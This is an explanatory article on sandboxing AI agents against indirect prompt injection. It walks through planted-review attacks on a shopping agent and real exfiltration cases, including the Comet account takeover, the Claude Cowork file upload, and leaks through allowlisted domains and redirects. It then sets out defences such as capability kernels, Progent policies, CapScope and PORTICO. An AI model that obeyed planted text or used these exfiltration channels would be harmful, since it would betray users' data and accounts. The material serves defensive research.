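# Sandboxing LLM plugins that read web content

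## How text on a web page can make a plugin act

A plugin is a software component through which a language model reads from or acts on the outside world, such as a browser, a page fetcher or an email tool. An agent is a language model that uses one or more plugins in a loop, observing, choosing an action and seeing the result each time. Agents shop, fill in forms, answer messages and book travel, all of which requires reading text that strangers wrote. Some strangers plant text for agents to find, and planted text that a model follows as if it were an instruction from the user is called indirect prompt injection. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) explains that in direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person typing to the model. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is whoever owns or supplies the material that the agent reads, and the user is the victim.

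One response is to sandbox the plugin, which means using ordinary software outside the model to limit what the plugin can read, do and contact. These limits are meant to keep the model from doing much harm if it follows planted text. They don't help it recognise such text.

*Not what you've signed up for* introduced indirect prompt injection in February 2023, a month before OpenAI launched the first ChatGPT plugins. OpenAI's announcement, *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), describes a browser plugin that could send only GET requests, the kind a browser uses to fetch a page, and so could not submit a form. The company's testers had already found that plugins without safeguards could carry out prompt injection. By May the security researcher Johann Rehberger had a working attack, which Willison described in *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*. One plugin fetched a page with instructions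 in it, a second read the user's latest email, and the first then sent the email text out by loading a web address that contained it. A GET-only rule would not have stopped this, because loading an address is a page fetch. Agents later moved into the user's own browser. OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, and Clubic's *OpenAI ferme ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity Comet est au point mort* (2026) gave 9 August 2026 as its last day. The agent features remained available in a desktop app and a Chrome extension, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Shutters Its Browser Amidst Major Changes* (2026). In September 2026 Ofonagoro (2026), in *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents*, listed agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon, along with Anthropic's Claude in Chrome. A month later Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send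 messages*, reported that ChatGPT's Work mode could fill in forms, send messages and download files in tabs the user already had open.

### An order for a coffee maker

Suppose a user asks an agent to order the best coffee maker under $50 from an online shop. The user has an account there, with a delivery address and a card on file, and the agent's browser plugin is logged in to it. On one product page, among the honest reviews, somebody has planted a review meant for agents. The planter wants three things:

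- (a) The address leak: the agent sends the user's home address to an outside site.
- (b) The delivery change: the agent replaces the delivery address in the shop account with one of the planter's choosing.
- (c) The steered choice: the agent buys the planter's product, whether or not it is the best one.

An attacker can do this without breaking into the shop's site. Promptfoo's *LLM Security Database*, a catalogue of published attacks on language models, lists reviews, posts, seller listings, advertisements and embedded content among the places where an attacker's text can steer a web agent. In each case, the attacker is an ordinary contributor to a site that the user has good reason to trust. Attackers also build their own sites for this purpose. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found live sites with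 hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

### One turn of the loop

At the start of each turn, the program that runs the agent assembles the model's context, which is all the text the model will read. The context contains the developer's standing instructions, a description of each tool, the user's request and a record of the steps so far. The model then produces more text, some of it in a fixed format that the program recognises as a tool call, such as the name of an "open page" operation followed by the address of a page about a coffee maker.

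The tool call has no effect until another process acts on it, because a language model can only emit text, as OpenAI put it when it launched plugins. The surrounding program passes the call to the browser plugin, which loads the page. The program then adds the result to the context as extracted text, a screenshot, or both. The context now includes the price, the wattage, forty reviews from people who own the machine, and the planted review.

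Then the model runs again over the whole context. The next tool call would open another coffee maker for comparison, but if the planted review has worked, it opens the account settings instead. Both calls have the same format, and the plugin executes either one. A tool call doesn't record which words in the context led to it, so a plugin that simply executes the calls it receives can't detect that a stranger's review, not the user, prompted the visit to the settings page.

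The useful time for a sandbox to intervene is after the model outputs a tool call and before the plugin acts on it. At that point the call is only a request, so ordinary code can inspect it, check it against a policy (the written rules for allowing an action, refusing it or referring it to the user) and reject it.

### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Older software had a similar problem, SQL injection, and has largely solved it. An attacker types a database command into a web form, and a poorly written program pastes it into its own query, which the database then runs. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the user's input separately, so that the database never interprets the input as a command. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that language models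 have no equivalent fix, because they don't separate instructions from data as a database does. A model receives a single sequence of tokens, the fragments into which it splits text, and only predicts the next token. He thinks it very possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries eliminated SQL injection.

Developers try to mark the boundary by wrapping each stretch of the context in tags that name its role, such as system, user or tool output, and by training the model to treat tool output as information that carries no authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how far these tags register inside the model. They wrapped identical copies of ordinary web passages in each of five role tags, then trained a simple classifier, or probe, to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the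 text was the same under every tag, the probe could learn only the effect of the tag itself.

They then applied the probe to text that was written in the style of a user's message but tagged as tool output, which is roughly the position of the planted review. In one model, the style outweighed the tag, and the probe gave the text an average 88% probability of being the user's words and 9% of being tool output. This confusion correlated with real failures. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe measured the least confusion to 70% where it measured the most. When the team kept the argument of their attack text but removed its characteristic style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%, which suggests that style is a cause of the attacks' success.

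Researchers disagree about how permanent this vulnerability is. Ye and his co-authors attribute it to a flaw in how models represent roles, which they say current training hides by teaching models to recognise familiar attacks. OpenAI is more hopeful about the long run. In *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), it expects a sufficiently intelligent model to resist manipulation better than a human would, but adds that such a model will not always be feasible or affordable. OpenAI also reports that the most effective attacks now look less like stray commands and more like social engineering, which gives people plausible reasons to do the wrong thing. In one example, an email about staff restructuring, filled with believable office detail, asked an assistant to submit an employee's name and address to a "compliance" system. The attack worked half the time in testing with one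 particular user request.

That development matters for the coffee maker because even a model that always knew who was speaking would not prevent all three attacks. The address leak and the delivery change require the model to do something the shopper didn't ask for, but the steered choice does not. A glowing review that claims the rival machines leak, without giving any instructions, is the kind of material the agent went to the page to collect. The model can correctly label the review as a stranger's opinion and still give it too much weight.

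### What the plugin's logins add

If the model had no tools, the worst outcome of the planted review would be a silly answer. The harm comes from ambient authority, the power an agent has because of where it runs. When a person logs in to a shop, the shop gives the browser a cookie, a small token that the browser attaches to every later request to that shop. A plugin that controls the same browser sends the same cookie, so if it requests a change of delivery address, the shop's server treats the request as valid and makes the change. The agent has this power because it runs in the user's browser, not because anyone decided it needed it to buy a coffee maker. It has the same power over the user's email, bank and anything else in a logged-in tab.

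Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone who lacks its privileges gets it to use them on their behalf. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and concludes that designers should assume an injection could do as much damage as an attacker with direct access to the agent's tools.

*Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes an August 2025 demonstration of an attack that Chaikin built against Comet, Perplexity's agentic browser. Both work for Brave, which makes a competing browser, but the steps are specific enough to judge on their own. The attacker left a comment on a Reddit post, with instructions hidden behind a spoiler tag. When a user opened the post and clicked the button for a summary, Comet's assistant went to the user's Perplexity account page and read the email address. It started a login with that address, which made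 Perplexity send a one-time password. The assistant then opened Gmail, where the user was already logged in, and read the password. It posted the address and password as a reply to the original comment, where the attacker could use them to take over the account.

The user did nothing after the first click, and the task was to summarise a page, which requires no logins. Browsers' same-origin policy, which stops code on one website from reading another, gave no protection because the agent visited each site as the user. Brave reported the flaw on 25 July and believed on 13 August that Perplexity had fixed it. After publishing a week later, Brave found that the fix was incomplete.

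### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, reduced the conditions for this kind of theft to three: the agent has access to private data, it is exposed to untrusted content, and it can send data out. Untrusted content is anything the agent reads that someone other than the user or a trusted operator could have written. When all three conditions are met, an attacker can get the private data sent to them, which is called exfiltration. A tool that can load an image or call a web service is enough to meet the last condition, because it can put stolen text in the address it requests. Even a link that the user later clicks can send the data out.

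The Comet attack had all three, with a public Reddit reply as the outgoing channel. The address leak in the coffee-maker example has them too. The user's address is the private data, the review is the untrusted content, and any request to the attacker's site is the outgoing channel. The leak fails if any one of the three is missing. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, considers the outgoing channel by far the easiest to restrict without making the agent much less useful. This seems right for shopping, since an agent buying from one shop has little reason to contact anywhere else.

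The trifecta only tests for data theft, though, so it misses the other two attacks. The delivery change sends nothing to an outside site. The agent copies the new address from the review into the shop's account form, and a parcel goes to the wrong house. The steered choice needs no private data and no outgoing channel beyond the purchase the user ordered. OpenAI borrows a broader pair of terms from older security engineering that covers these cases better. An attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the agent, and a sink, which is an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances. The review is the source in all three attacks. The sink is an outside request in the leak, the account form in the delivery change, and the "buy" button in the steered choice, which a sandbox can't block because the agent's job is to buy.

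### Fixed rules against trained judgement

Developers can improve the model's judgement or limit what it can access and do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, works on judgement by putting injections into simulated web pages during training and rewarding the model for refusing them. When the agent is in use, separate classifiers also scan incoming content for likely attacks. Methods like these stop many crude attempts and let users keep every feature, but they can't guarantee that an attack will fail. Willison writes that a filter that catches 95% of attacks would be "very much a failing grade" in web security, because an attacker can rephrase and try again. OpenAI says that filters on incoming text usually miss fully developed social engineering.

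A deterministic limit is a check by fixed code that gives the same answer whatever text the model has read. For example, a rule might block every outgoing request except those to the coffee shop. It stops any request to the attacker's site, however the review is worded, because the review's text never reaches the code that decides. But the rule blocks only what its terms cover, so it always allows the delivery change, which is a request to the shop.

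The case for putting fixed limits around the model rests heavily on adaptive testing, in which attackers know the defence and keep revising their attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences that relied on prompting, training, filters or secret checks. They broke most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported near-zero attack success for the majority. David C likewise thinks designers should put more effort into deterministic safeguards that constrain what the system can do, and less into keeping malicious text away from the model.

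### Measuring harm and usefulness

A limit that blocks everything stops every attack but also stops the agent from doing its job, so tests of agents report at least two numbers. The definitions here follow *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. Benign utility is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes when nobody is attacking it. If an agent handles 100 coffee-maker orders on clean pages and gets 84 right, its benign utility is 84%. If it then handles 100 orders on pages with the planted review and leaks the address in 6, the attack success rate for the leak is 6%. Many tests add a third figure, utility under attack, which counts the cases where the agent completes the user's task correctly despite an attack and without harmful side effects.

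Attack success rates from different tests are not directly comparable because they depend on how hard the attacker tried. For example, Anthropic reported a rate of 1.4% in November 2025 for its Opus 4.5 model with safeguards, against an attacker with 100 attempts in each test setting. A rate per attempt also does not translate directly into a risk per user, since one planted review stays on the page and is read by every agent that visits it.

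AgentDojo, from June 2024, is one of two benchmarks that recur in research on sandboxing. It combines 97 user tasks in simulated office, Slack, travel and banking settings with attackers' goals to make 629 security cases. Fixed code scores each case by checking what changed. The original results are for models that are now several generations old, but researchers still use its tasks, as in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

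*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) tests agents in conditions closer to real browsing. The agents work on live copies of the code-hosting site GitLab and a Reddit-like forum, and the attacker can post on these sites like any other member but cannot alter the sites themselves. With models from 2024 and early 2025, attacks partially succeeded in up to 86% of cases, but the agents often struggled to finish what the attacker wanted, which the team called "security by incompetence".

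Low attack success rates in earlier tests may show only that the agents were too weak to carry out the attacks. An agent that can't find the account settings will never change the delivery address, so it will look safe until a better model replaces it. Debenedetti and colleagues found in 2024 that the more capable models in their test tended to be easier to attack. Newer benchmarks set longer tasks. *StepGuard* (2026) uses one called AgentDyn, whose tasks include shopping. Some of its third-party instructions are helpful and the agent should follow them, so a defence that ignores every instruction on a page scores lower on usefulness.

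## Isolating the plugin and granting only the tools a task needs

A sandbox can isolate the process a plugin runs in, so that the operating system refuses to open certain files or connections for it. It can also restrict which calls the plugin will accept from the model. Both limits follow the rule of least privilege, that a program should have only the permissions its current task needs. Process isolation is older and better tested, but it does little to stop the planted review from changing the delivery address.

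### What each layer of isolation keeps from the plugin

The lightest form of isolation leaves the plugin on the user's machine and attaches rules to its process. A program has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file or a network connection, and the kernel can block the request. A page fetcher confined to one folder can't read the user's SSH keys, the files that log a developer in to other computers. Any program the fetcher starts has the same limits. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that both file and network rules are necessary. A hijacked agent could send the keys to an attacker if there were no network rules, or escape the sandbox and regain network access if there were no file rules.

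A container gives the process its own file system and its own list of running programs, usually while sharing the host machine's kernel. The user's files are not in it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, describes containers on the company's servers that run code for its chat site, claude.ai. Each container's files last for one session, so a file created because of planted text can't carry over to the next one, but the user also has no lasting workspace.

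A virtual machine also has its own kernel. A program that takes over that kernel is still confined to the virtual machine, and the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine, controls what the program can reach. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that contains a folder the user selects and little else from the host. The user's credentials stay outside. The agent's loop originally ran inside too, so the whole product stopped working when the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the loop outside and kept only code execution inside. It also moved out local MCP servers, which are programs that supply an agent with extra tools, partly because some of them had to work with other software on the host. These servers now run like any other program the user installs.

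Isolation software has its own flaws. Anthropic reports that in its products, the code it had written around mature components failed, but the components themselves did not.

A browser running inside any of these layers keeps its logins. To keep the plugin logged out, the user needs a separate browser profile, which is where a browser stores cookies, saved passwords and history. A new profile has no cookies, so the plugin isn't logged in to any site. In the attack on Comet described earlier, the assistant would have reached a login page instead of the user's Gmail. A logged-out agent can still compare coffee makers, but the user has to place the order. A separate profile logged in only to the shop lets the agent place the order and keeps the user's email and bank out of reach, though the delivery change is still possible.

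In *Building Browser Agents*, Vardanyan (2025) recommends dividing the work further among specialised agents that can each open only a few sites. For example, an agent that researches people on LinkedIn would have no access to email. Vardanyan founded a browser-agent company and bases this advice on experience running its product.

### Claude Code's sandbox

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on the developer's own machine. At launch, it could read files freely but had to ask the user before writing a file, running a shell command or using the network. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these prompts and paid less attention as the prompts piled up. It then added a sandbox where commands can run without a prompt if they stay within set limits. In Anthropic's internal use, permission prompts fell by 84%, though that figure doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox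 stopped.

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code on Linux uses a tool called bubblewrap to confine each shell command, which runs with no direct network connection. On macOS, it uses the system's Seatbelt framework. On both, network traffic has to pass through a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks each destination against a list. A command can write to the project folder and a temporary folder, but not to Claude Code's settings files, because it could then grant itself more permissions.

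By default, a sandboxed command can read almost the whole computer, including files that hold passwords and keys. An internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 shows the risk. A researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt listed routine setup steps and, among them, told Claude to read the employee's Amazon cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, a filter had nothing suspicious to catch. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outgoing connections could have helped.

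Developers can block commands from reading particular credential files, or they can mask a credential. With masking, the command receives a placeholder and the proxy substitutes the real value on requests to approved hosts, so a hijacked command can use the credential but can't steal it.

For an agent that reads web pages, the larger gap is in what the sandbox covers. It is off by default and confines only shell commands. WebFetch, the tool that loads web pages, runs outside it under separate permission rules, and local MCP servers run outside it with the user's full access. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside, often after a prompt. If a required component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands with no sandbox at all. Developers can forbid both behaviors in the settings. To confine the web tools and plugins too, a developer has to run the entire Claude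 Code process in a container, a virtual machine or the standalone version of the sandbox.

### Keeping plugins apart from one another

When the whole agent runs in one sandbox, its plugins share one model, so text from the page fetcher can still direct the email tool. *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that runs each plugin in its own isolated environment with its own instance of the model. A central program, the hub, receives the user's request and routes it to the right plugin. When one plugin needs another, it sends a request in a fixed format through the hub, and the user must approve the exchange.

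An email might contain hidden instructions to fetch private documents from the user's cloud drive. In an ordinary agent, the model that reads the email can also call the drive. In IsolateGPT, the email plugin's model can only send a request to the hub, and the user can refuse it. Wu and colleagues tested attacks in which one plugin tried to alter another's behaviour or steal its data, and the isolation protected against them. On standard benchmark requests, IsolateGPT did everything an unisolated version did, and it took less than 30% longer for about three quarters of them.

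*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) notes that the team behind a later system, ACE, has since demonstrated stronger attacks that work against this design. The design also can't help when one plugin both reads the hostile text and performs the harmful action. In the coffee-maker example, the browser plugin reads the planted review and controls the account form, so the attack never has to pass through a hub.

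### Why a stronger wall does not stop a bad order

The shop receives both the order and the delivery change as valid requests from the user's logged-in browser. Even a virtual machine with no flaws would let both through, because the agent needs access to the shop to do its job.

Alhindi's November 2026 study measured how much isolation achieves by itself. It used seL4, a kernel of about 10,000 lines of code. A program on seL4 starts with no capabilities and can use only those it receives. A capability is a permission, held and checked outside the model, to perform a stated operation on a stated resource. For certain configurations, mathematical proofs show that a program on seL4 can change only what its capabilities cover.

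Alhindi ran the banking and Slack parts of AgentDojo, the benchmark introduced earlier, with gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. These parts contain 249 attack cases and 37 ordinary tasks, and the agent attempted each one three times in each of three setups. In the first setup, the agent ran as an ordinary program. In the second, it ran in an isolated seL4 compartment with a capability for every function. In the third, it ran in the same compartment with capabilities only for the functions the user's task required. The model was given the full list of functions in all three setups.

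| Setup | Attack success rate | User's tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary program, every function | 52% | 46% |
| seL4 compartment, every function | 48% | 46% |
| seL4 compartment, needed functions only | 7% | 43% |

The compartment alone made almost no difference, and Alhindi attributes the four-point gap to variation between runs. Removing functions caused the large drop. During the attacks, the fooled model attempted 2,095 calls to functions it hadn't been granted, and the kernel refused every one.

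A simpler filter with the same list of functions would probably have done about as well against a fooled model. The kernel matters more if an attacker controls the agent's code and can bypass checks inside it. To simulate this, Alhindi replaced the model with a script that made every call the attacker needed. The script succeeded in 248 of 249 cases when every function was available. When only the functions each task needed were available, the kernel stopped 181 of those 248, or 73%.

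Every attack that still succeeded used only functions that the user's task required. The agent had `send_money` so that it could pay a bill, but it could pay anyone with it. About half of the attacks that fooled the model used this function and named the attacker as the recipient.

The 7% is close to a best case, because Alhindi took each list of functions from AgentDojo's reference solutions. Someone who had to choose the functions before knowing the task would probably grant more. Restricting functions may also reduce usefulness, since benign utility fell from 68% in the unrestricted compartment to 58% in the restricted one. The difference was not statistically significant, but 37 tasks are too few to rule out a real loss.

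### A policy for an email tool

To stop a payment to the wrong person, a policy has to constrain the arguments of a tool call, which are the values the model fills in, such as the recipient and the amount. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) introduces a small language for writing such policies. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its arguments.

Suppose that after ordering the coffee maker, the user asks the agent to find the shop's confirmation email and tell Sam when the parcel will arrive. In a simplified form of Progent's notation, the policy could be:

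```
allow   search_emails  when  sender == "orders@shop.example"
allow   send_email     when  to == "sam@home.example"
                       and   attachments.length == 0
forbid  send_email     when  body matches "[0-9]{16}"
```

Progent checks each call before the tool runs, starting with that tool's forbid rules. If one matches, Progent blocks the call. If an allow rule matches instead, the call goes ahead. If no rule matches, Progent blocks the call by default. The agent then gets an error message with the reason and can carry on with the task.

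If an attacker plants instructions in the confirmation email to collect the user's other mail and forward it to a stranger, the policy blocks both the search for other senders' messages and the email to the stranger. It would also block deleting messages, since no rule allows it. The last line of the policy blocks an email that contains sixteen digits in a row, as a card number would. It would miss the same number written with spaces, which is a common weakness of rules that list what to forbid. The agent could still tell Sam the wrong date, because the policy doesn't restrict the rest of the message.

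Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, with little change in the number of tasks completed. A filter that kept or removed whole tools, regardless of their arguments, let more attacks through and broke more ordinary tasks. On ASB, another benchmark for attacks on agents, Progent cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. In most of the attacks that still succeeded, the attacker's tool had a name and description very similar to those of a legitimate tool. Rules written by hand with extra knowledge of the tools reduced the rate to zero.

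Progent excludes attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as a seller tricking an agent into favouring one product among several valid choices, as in the coffee-maker order. It also doesn't apply to agents that work by clicking on a screen, where a call may contain a screen position but no recipient.

### Fixing the policy before the agent reads anything

Few users would write a policy by hand for every request, so Progent has a language model write the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent reads any outside content. If the model wrote it after reading the planted email, the email could cause it to add the stranger's address to the allowed recipients, and the fixed code would then allow the theft. When Shi and colleagues kept the first policy unchanged for the whole task, the attack success rate on AgentDojo was 2.5%.

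Some tasks can't work this way, because the user's request doesn't contain all the details. In the team's main example, the user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list from an email. The list includes posting a summary of recent messages to the user's Slack. No policy written from the request alone would have allowed the Slack tool.

Progent deals with this by separating changes that reduce the agent's permissions from changes that add to them. Write A(P) for the set of all tool calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if

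A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that it allows nothing the old policy refused. Progent applies a narrowing automatically. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. To tell them apart, Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. The solver looks for a call that P′ would allow and P would refuse. No language model takes part in this check, so planted text can't influence the answer.

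In the Slack example, adding the Slack tool is an expansion. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, restricting the tool to that recipient is a narrowing. If a planted message then leads the model to propose adding `send_email`, the solver marks the change as an expansion, and someone can reject it.

The protection depends on that person or setting. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that hostile tool results may lead Progent's updates to loosen the limits. The objection holds if nobody reviews expansions, as in the test that produced the 1.0% result, where Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically to represent a careless user. The low rate shows that AgentDojo's attacks rarely fooled the model that writes the updates, but an attacker who targeted that model might do better. Rejecting all expansions lowered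 the rate further, and careful human review brought it to zero. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so a reviewer would have had few decisions to make.

### Giving each agent its own permissions

Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, take a stricter approach for coding agents. Their system, CapScope, limits the agent's permissions before it opens any files. A separate model call receives the developer's request and the names of the project's files, but not their contents. It predicts which files the task will need to read or change and which commands it will need to run. Ordinary code turns the prediction into capabilities and stores them where the agent can't alter them, and only the user can add more later.

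CapScope also divides these capabilities among several agents. Suppose a developer asks for a fix to some failing tests. A coordinating agent assigns one sub-agent, the runner, to run the tests and another, the patcher, to edit the code. An attacker has planted a test file that prints an official-looking notice that a signing key has changed and the new one must be written into a certain source file. The new key is the attacker's. A single policy for the whole task has to allow changes to source files so that the bug can be fixed, which means it allows this change too. Under CapScope, the runner reads the notice but has no capability to write source files.

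Bouras and his co-authors ran 300 trials on five small Python repairs, with planted text in five different places. The attack succeeded in 47 of 75 runs with no restrictions, and in 46 with a general list of forbidden files and commands. A policy written for the task and shared by all the agents reduced the successes to 33, and CapScope reduced them to 3.

The difference between the 33 and Progent's 1.0% seems to come from the attacks, since both policies were specific to the task. Bouras and colleagues chose actions that look like normal project work, such as running a local utility or writing a project file, and a task's policy often has to allow those. Many of AgentDojo's attacks call for a tool or recipient unrelated to the user's request, which makes them easier for a policy to exclude.

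CapScope completed 68 of 75 repairs, compared with 72 without restrictions. In two of the failures, the predicted ceiling left out a permission that the repair needed. The average run took 316 seconds instead of 145, partly because agents often repeated calls that CapScope had refused. All three successful attacks came through an instruction file called AGENTS.md. Planted text can influence which permissions the coordinating agent requests for its sub-agents, and CapScope will grant them if they fall below the ceiling.

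A shopping agent could use the same division. One sub-agent would read product pages without access to the account, and another would place the order without opening any reviews. But the first sub-agent has to tell the second which product to buy, and that message can contain planted text.

Alhindi tested this kind of leak with a team of five agents that paid suppliers' invoices. Only one agent could read email, and it had no access to the bank. A planted email contained an instruction for any AI assistant to change a supplier's bank details. In 23 of 40 runs, the agents passed the instruction along until it reached the coordinator, which had permission to edit the bank's list of payees. In 7 of those runs, the coordinator changed the supplier's account.

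Alhindi then replaced the email-reading agent with a small program that contained no model. The program extracted the invoice number, order number, total and supplier from each email and discarded the rest. In 40 more runs, no part of the note reached any agent. A shop's prices and product numbers would fit into fixed fields just as well, but reviews wouldn't, since their value to the shopper is mostly in the free text.

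### Withdrawing permissions

Suppose the shop emails a one-time code before it will accept the order. The agent needs to read that one email only once. If its permission to read email lasts until the task ends, text on any page it visits later could make it fetch another code, as the attacker did in the Comet demonstration.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, built a monitor called PORTICO that withdraws such permissions. It works from a written contract, which lists the permissions a coding agent has at the start, the ones it may request later and the events that end them. In the main example, the agent has to add a timeout setting to one file and carry it through to a second:

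1. The agent starts with access to the first file and its test.
2. It tries to read some packaging notes. PORTICO refuses, because the contract never allows them.
3. It requests the second file. The contract allows this, so PORTICO issues a handle, a token that works only for that file and only for the time being.
4. The agent uses the handle to read and edit the file.
5. The tests pass. PORTICO cancels the handle and removes it from the options that the model sees.
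6. The agent tries the old handle again, and PORTICO refuses.

The event that ends a permission has to come from a source that planted text can't imitate, such as a test that PORTICO ran or a decision by the user. PORTICO ignores any statement by the model that a stage is finished.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed all ten runs of the task. When the agent then tried to reread the file, PORTICO refused in all ten runs and the other version allowed it in all ten. In six other cases, the agent used an old handle to attempt a forbidden write. PORTICO blocked all six, and the other version allowed them. These tests show that the mechanism works when something tries to use an expired permission, but they were not designed to estimate how often a real attacker would find one worth using.

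PORTICO made the agent less reliable. On coding tasks that often needed extra permissions partway through, it completed 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 for a fixed list that allowed more from the start. A version that could not add to the starting permissions completed only 21%, so the ability to request more made a large difference. In further tests on real software projects, PORTICO succeeded in 31 of 42 cases, while the version that did not withdraw permissions succeeded in all 42. Some contracts had ended a permission too early or provided no way to renew it. Someone also has to write the contracts, and Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long that takes.

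Withdrawing a permission doesn't remove anything from the model's context. After the order goes through, the agent can no longer open the user's email, but the message it already read remains in the context, and the model can copy it into any call the policy still allows.

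## Limiting where data can be sent

A sandbox can narrow or close the outgoing channel, the third condition of the lethal trifecta, by limiting which addresses a plugin contacts.

### How an address carries data

The 2023 plugin attack stole an email by loading a web address that contained the email's text. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a browser sends a site the full address of each page it requests, and that sites commonly log those addresses. An attacker who runs the site can therefore read the stolen text in the log, even if the site never returns a page.

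An agent may be able to leak data without a browsing tool, because many chat programs display images in the model's answers and fetch each one from whatever address the model wrote. Rehberger reported this leak to OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023. According to his Embrace The Red blog post, *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Microsoft fixed it in Bing Chat that May with a Content-Security-Policy, a header that lists the hosts from which a browser may load a site's images and other content. OpenAI added a first check in December 2023, but its macOS and iOS apps lacked it.

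Link previews in messaging apps can also leak data. Slack and Telegram fetch a link as soon as it appears in a chat to show a preview. Without previews, the user would usually have to click the link before any data left. The security company PromptArmor found that OpenClaw, an agent people can talk to through messaging apps, was exposed to this by default on Telegram. An app that posts to Slack can turn off previews for its own messages, a precaution Willison (2024) credits to Rehberger.

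A case from May 2026 involved two features of Microsoft's Copilot Cowork that look safe separately. Cowork could send email without approval, but only to the user's own inbox, and those emails could contain images from outside sites. Opening one sent a request to whoever ran the site. Willison notes that the request could carry OneDrive links that let anyone download the user's files without logging in. A limit on the agent's own connections would not have stopped this, because the program that displayed the email made the request. The limit has to cover every program that displays what the model writes.

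### Lists of allowed domains

The most common limit is a list of allowed domains, like the one Claude Code's proxy checks before it lets a request out. Anthropic's documentation page *Web fetch tool* describes such a list for a tool that lets Claude read web pages. An entry for a domain also covers its subdomains, and a developer can narrow the entry to one part of a site. The documentation warns about lookalike names, such as an "amazon.com" whose first letter is the Cyrillic "а", and recommends plain ASCII names where possible.

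A list of allowed domains works only if attackers can't read the data sent to those domains. This is harder to judge than whether a reputable company owns a domain, and several products have misjudged it.

Some trusted domains let anyone collect data through them. The email app Superhuman allowed images from docs.google.com, which also hosts Google Forms, and a form can record data sent in a URL. Researchers showed in January 2026 that one planted email could make Superhuman send the contents of dozens of other emails to an attacker's form. Superhuman issued a fix. Google's coding tool Antigravity included webhook.site in its browser's default allowlist, although that site is designed to log incoming requests. In November 2025 Google listed data theft through the browser agent as a known issue it was working to fix.

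Claude Cowork had the same weakness with Anthropic's own domain. Its default allowlist included Anthropic's API, where any customer can upload files. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, published two days after the product's release, showed that planted text could make the agent upload the user's files to an attacker's account. Both accounts used the same host, so checking the host couldn't tell them apart. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* reports that the attack also worked on Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. Anthropic responded by updating Cowork's virtual machine to restrict file access, according to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*.

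Data can leak through an approved domain even if the domain doesn't store it. Claude Code had pre-approved all of huggingface.co, a site where anyone can publish AI models. The site counts how often each file is downloaded. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, explains that an attacker could leak data by having Claude fetch files from the attacker's own pages and using the download counts as a signal. The flaw lasted until version 2.1.163. According to the blogger dyb in *The Read-Only Lie*, Anthropic removed the domain from the pre-approved list.

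Redirects can also bypass a list of allowed domains. A site can answer a request by forwarding the browser to a different address, and many legitimate sites do. If the code checks only the first address, a request can start at an allowed domain and end at the attacker's. Oasis Security's *Claude.ai Prompt Injection to Data Exfiltration* describes an open redirect on claude.com, a page that forwards visitors to any address specified in the link. The company combined it with two other flaws to extract a user's private conversations, and Anthropic has since fixed the redirect. The general remedy is to check every address in the chain. Zyte, a web-scraping company, notes that Claude Code's fetch tool does not follow a redirect to a different host. Instead, the tool describes the redirect to the model, which then has to make a second call.

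A list of allowed domains can also go out of date. Salesforce's Agentforce, a system of agents for sales and support staff, still allowed images from a domain whose registration had expired. Researchers from Noma Security registered the domain and received data about a company's sales leads. Salesforce corrected the list and added a check that stops its agents from producing links to untrusted addresses.

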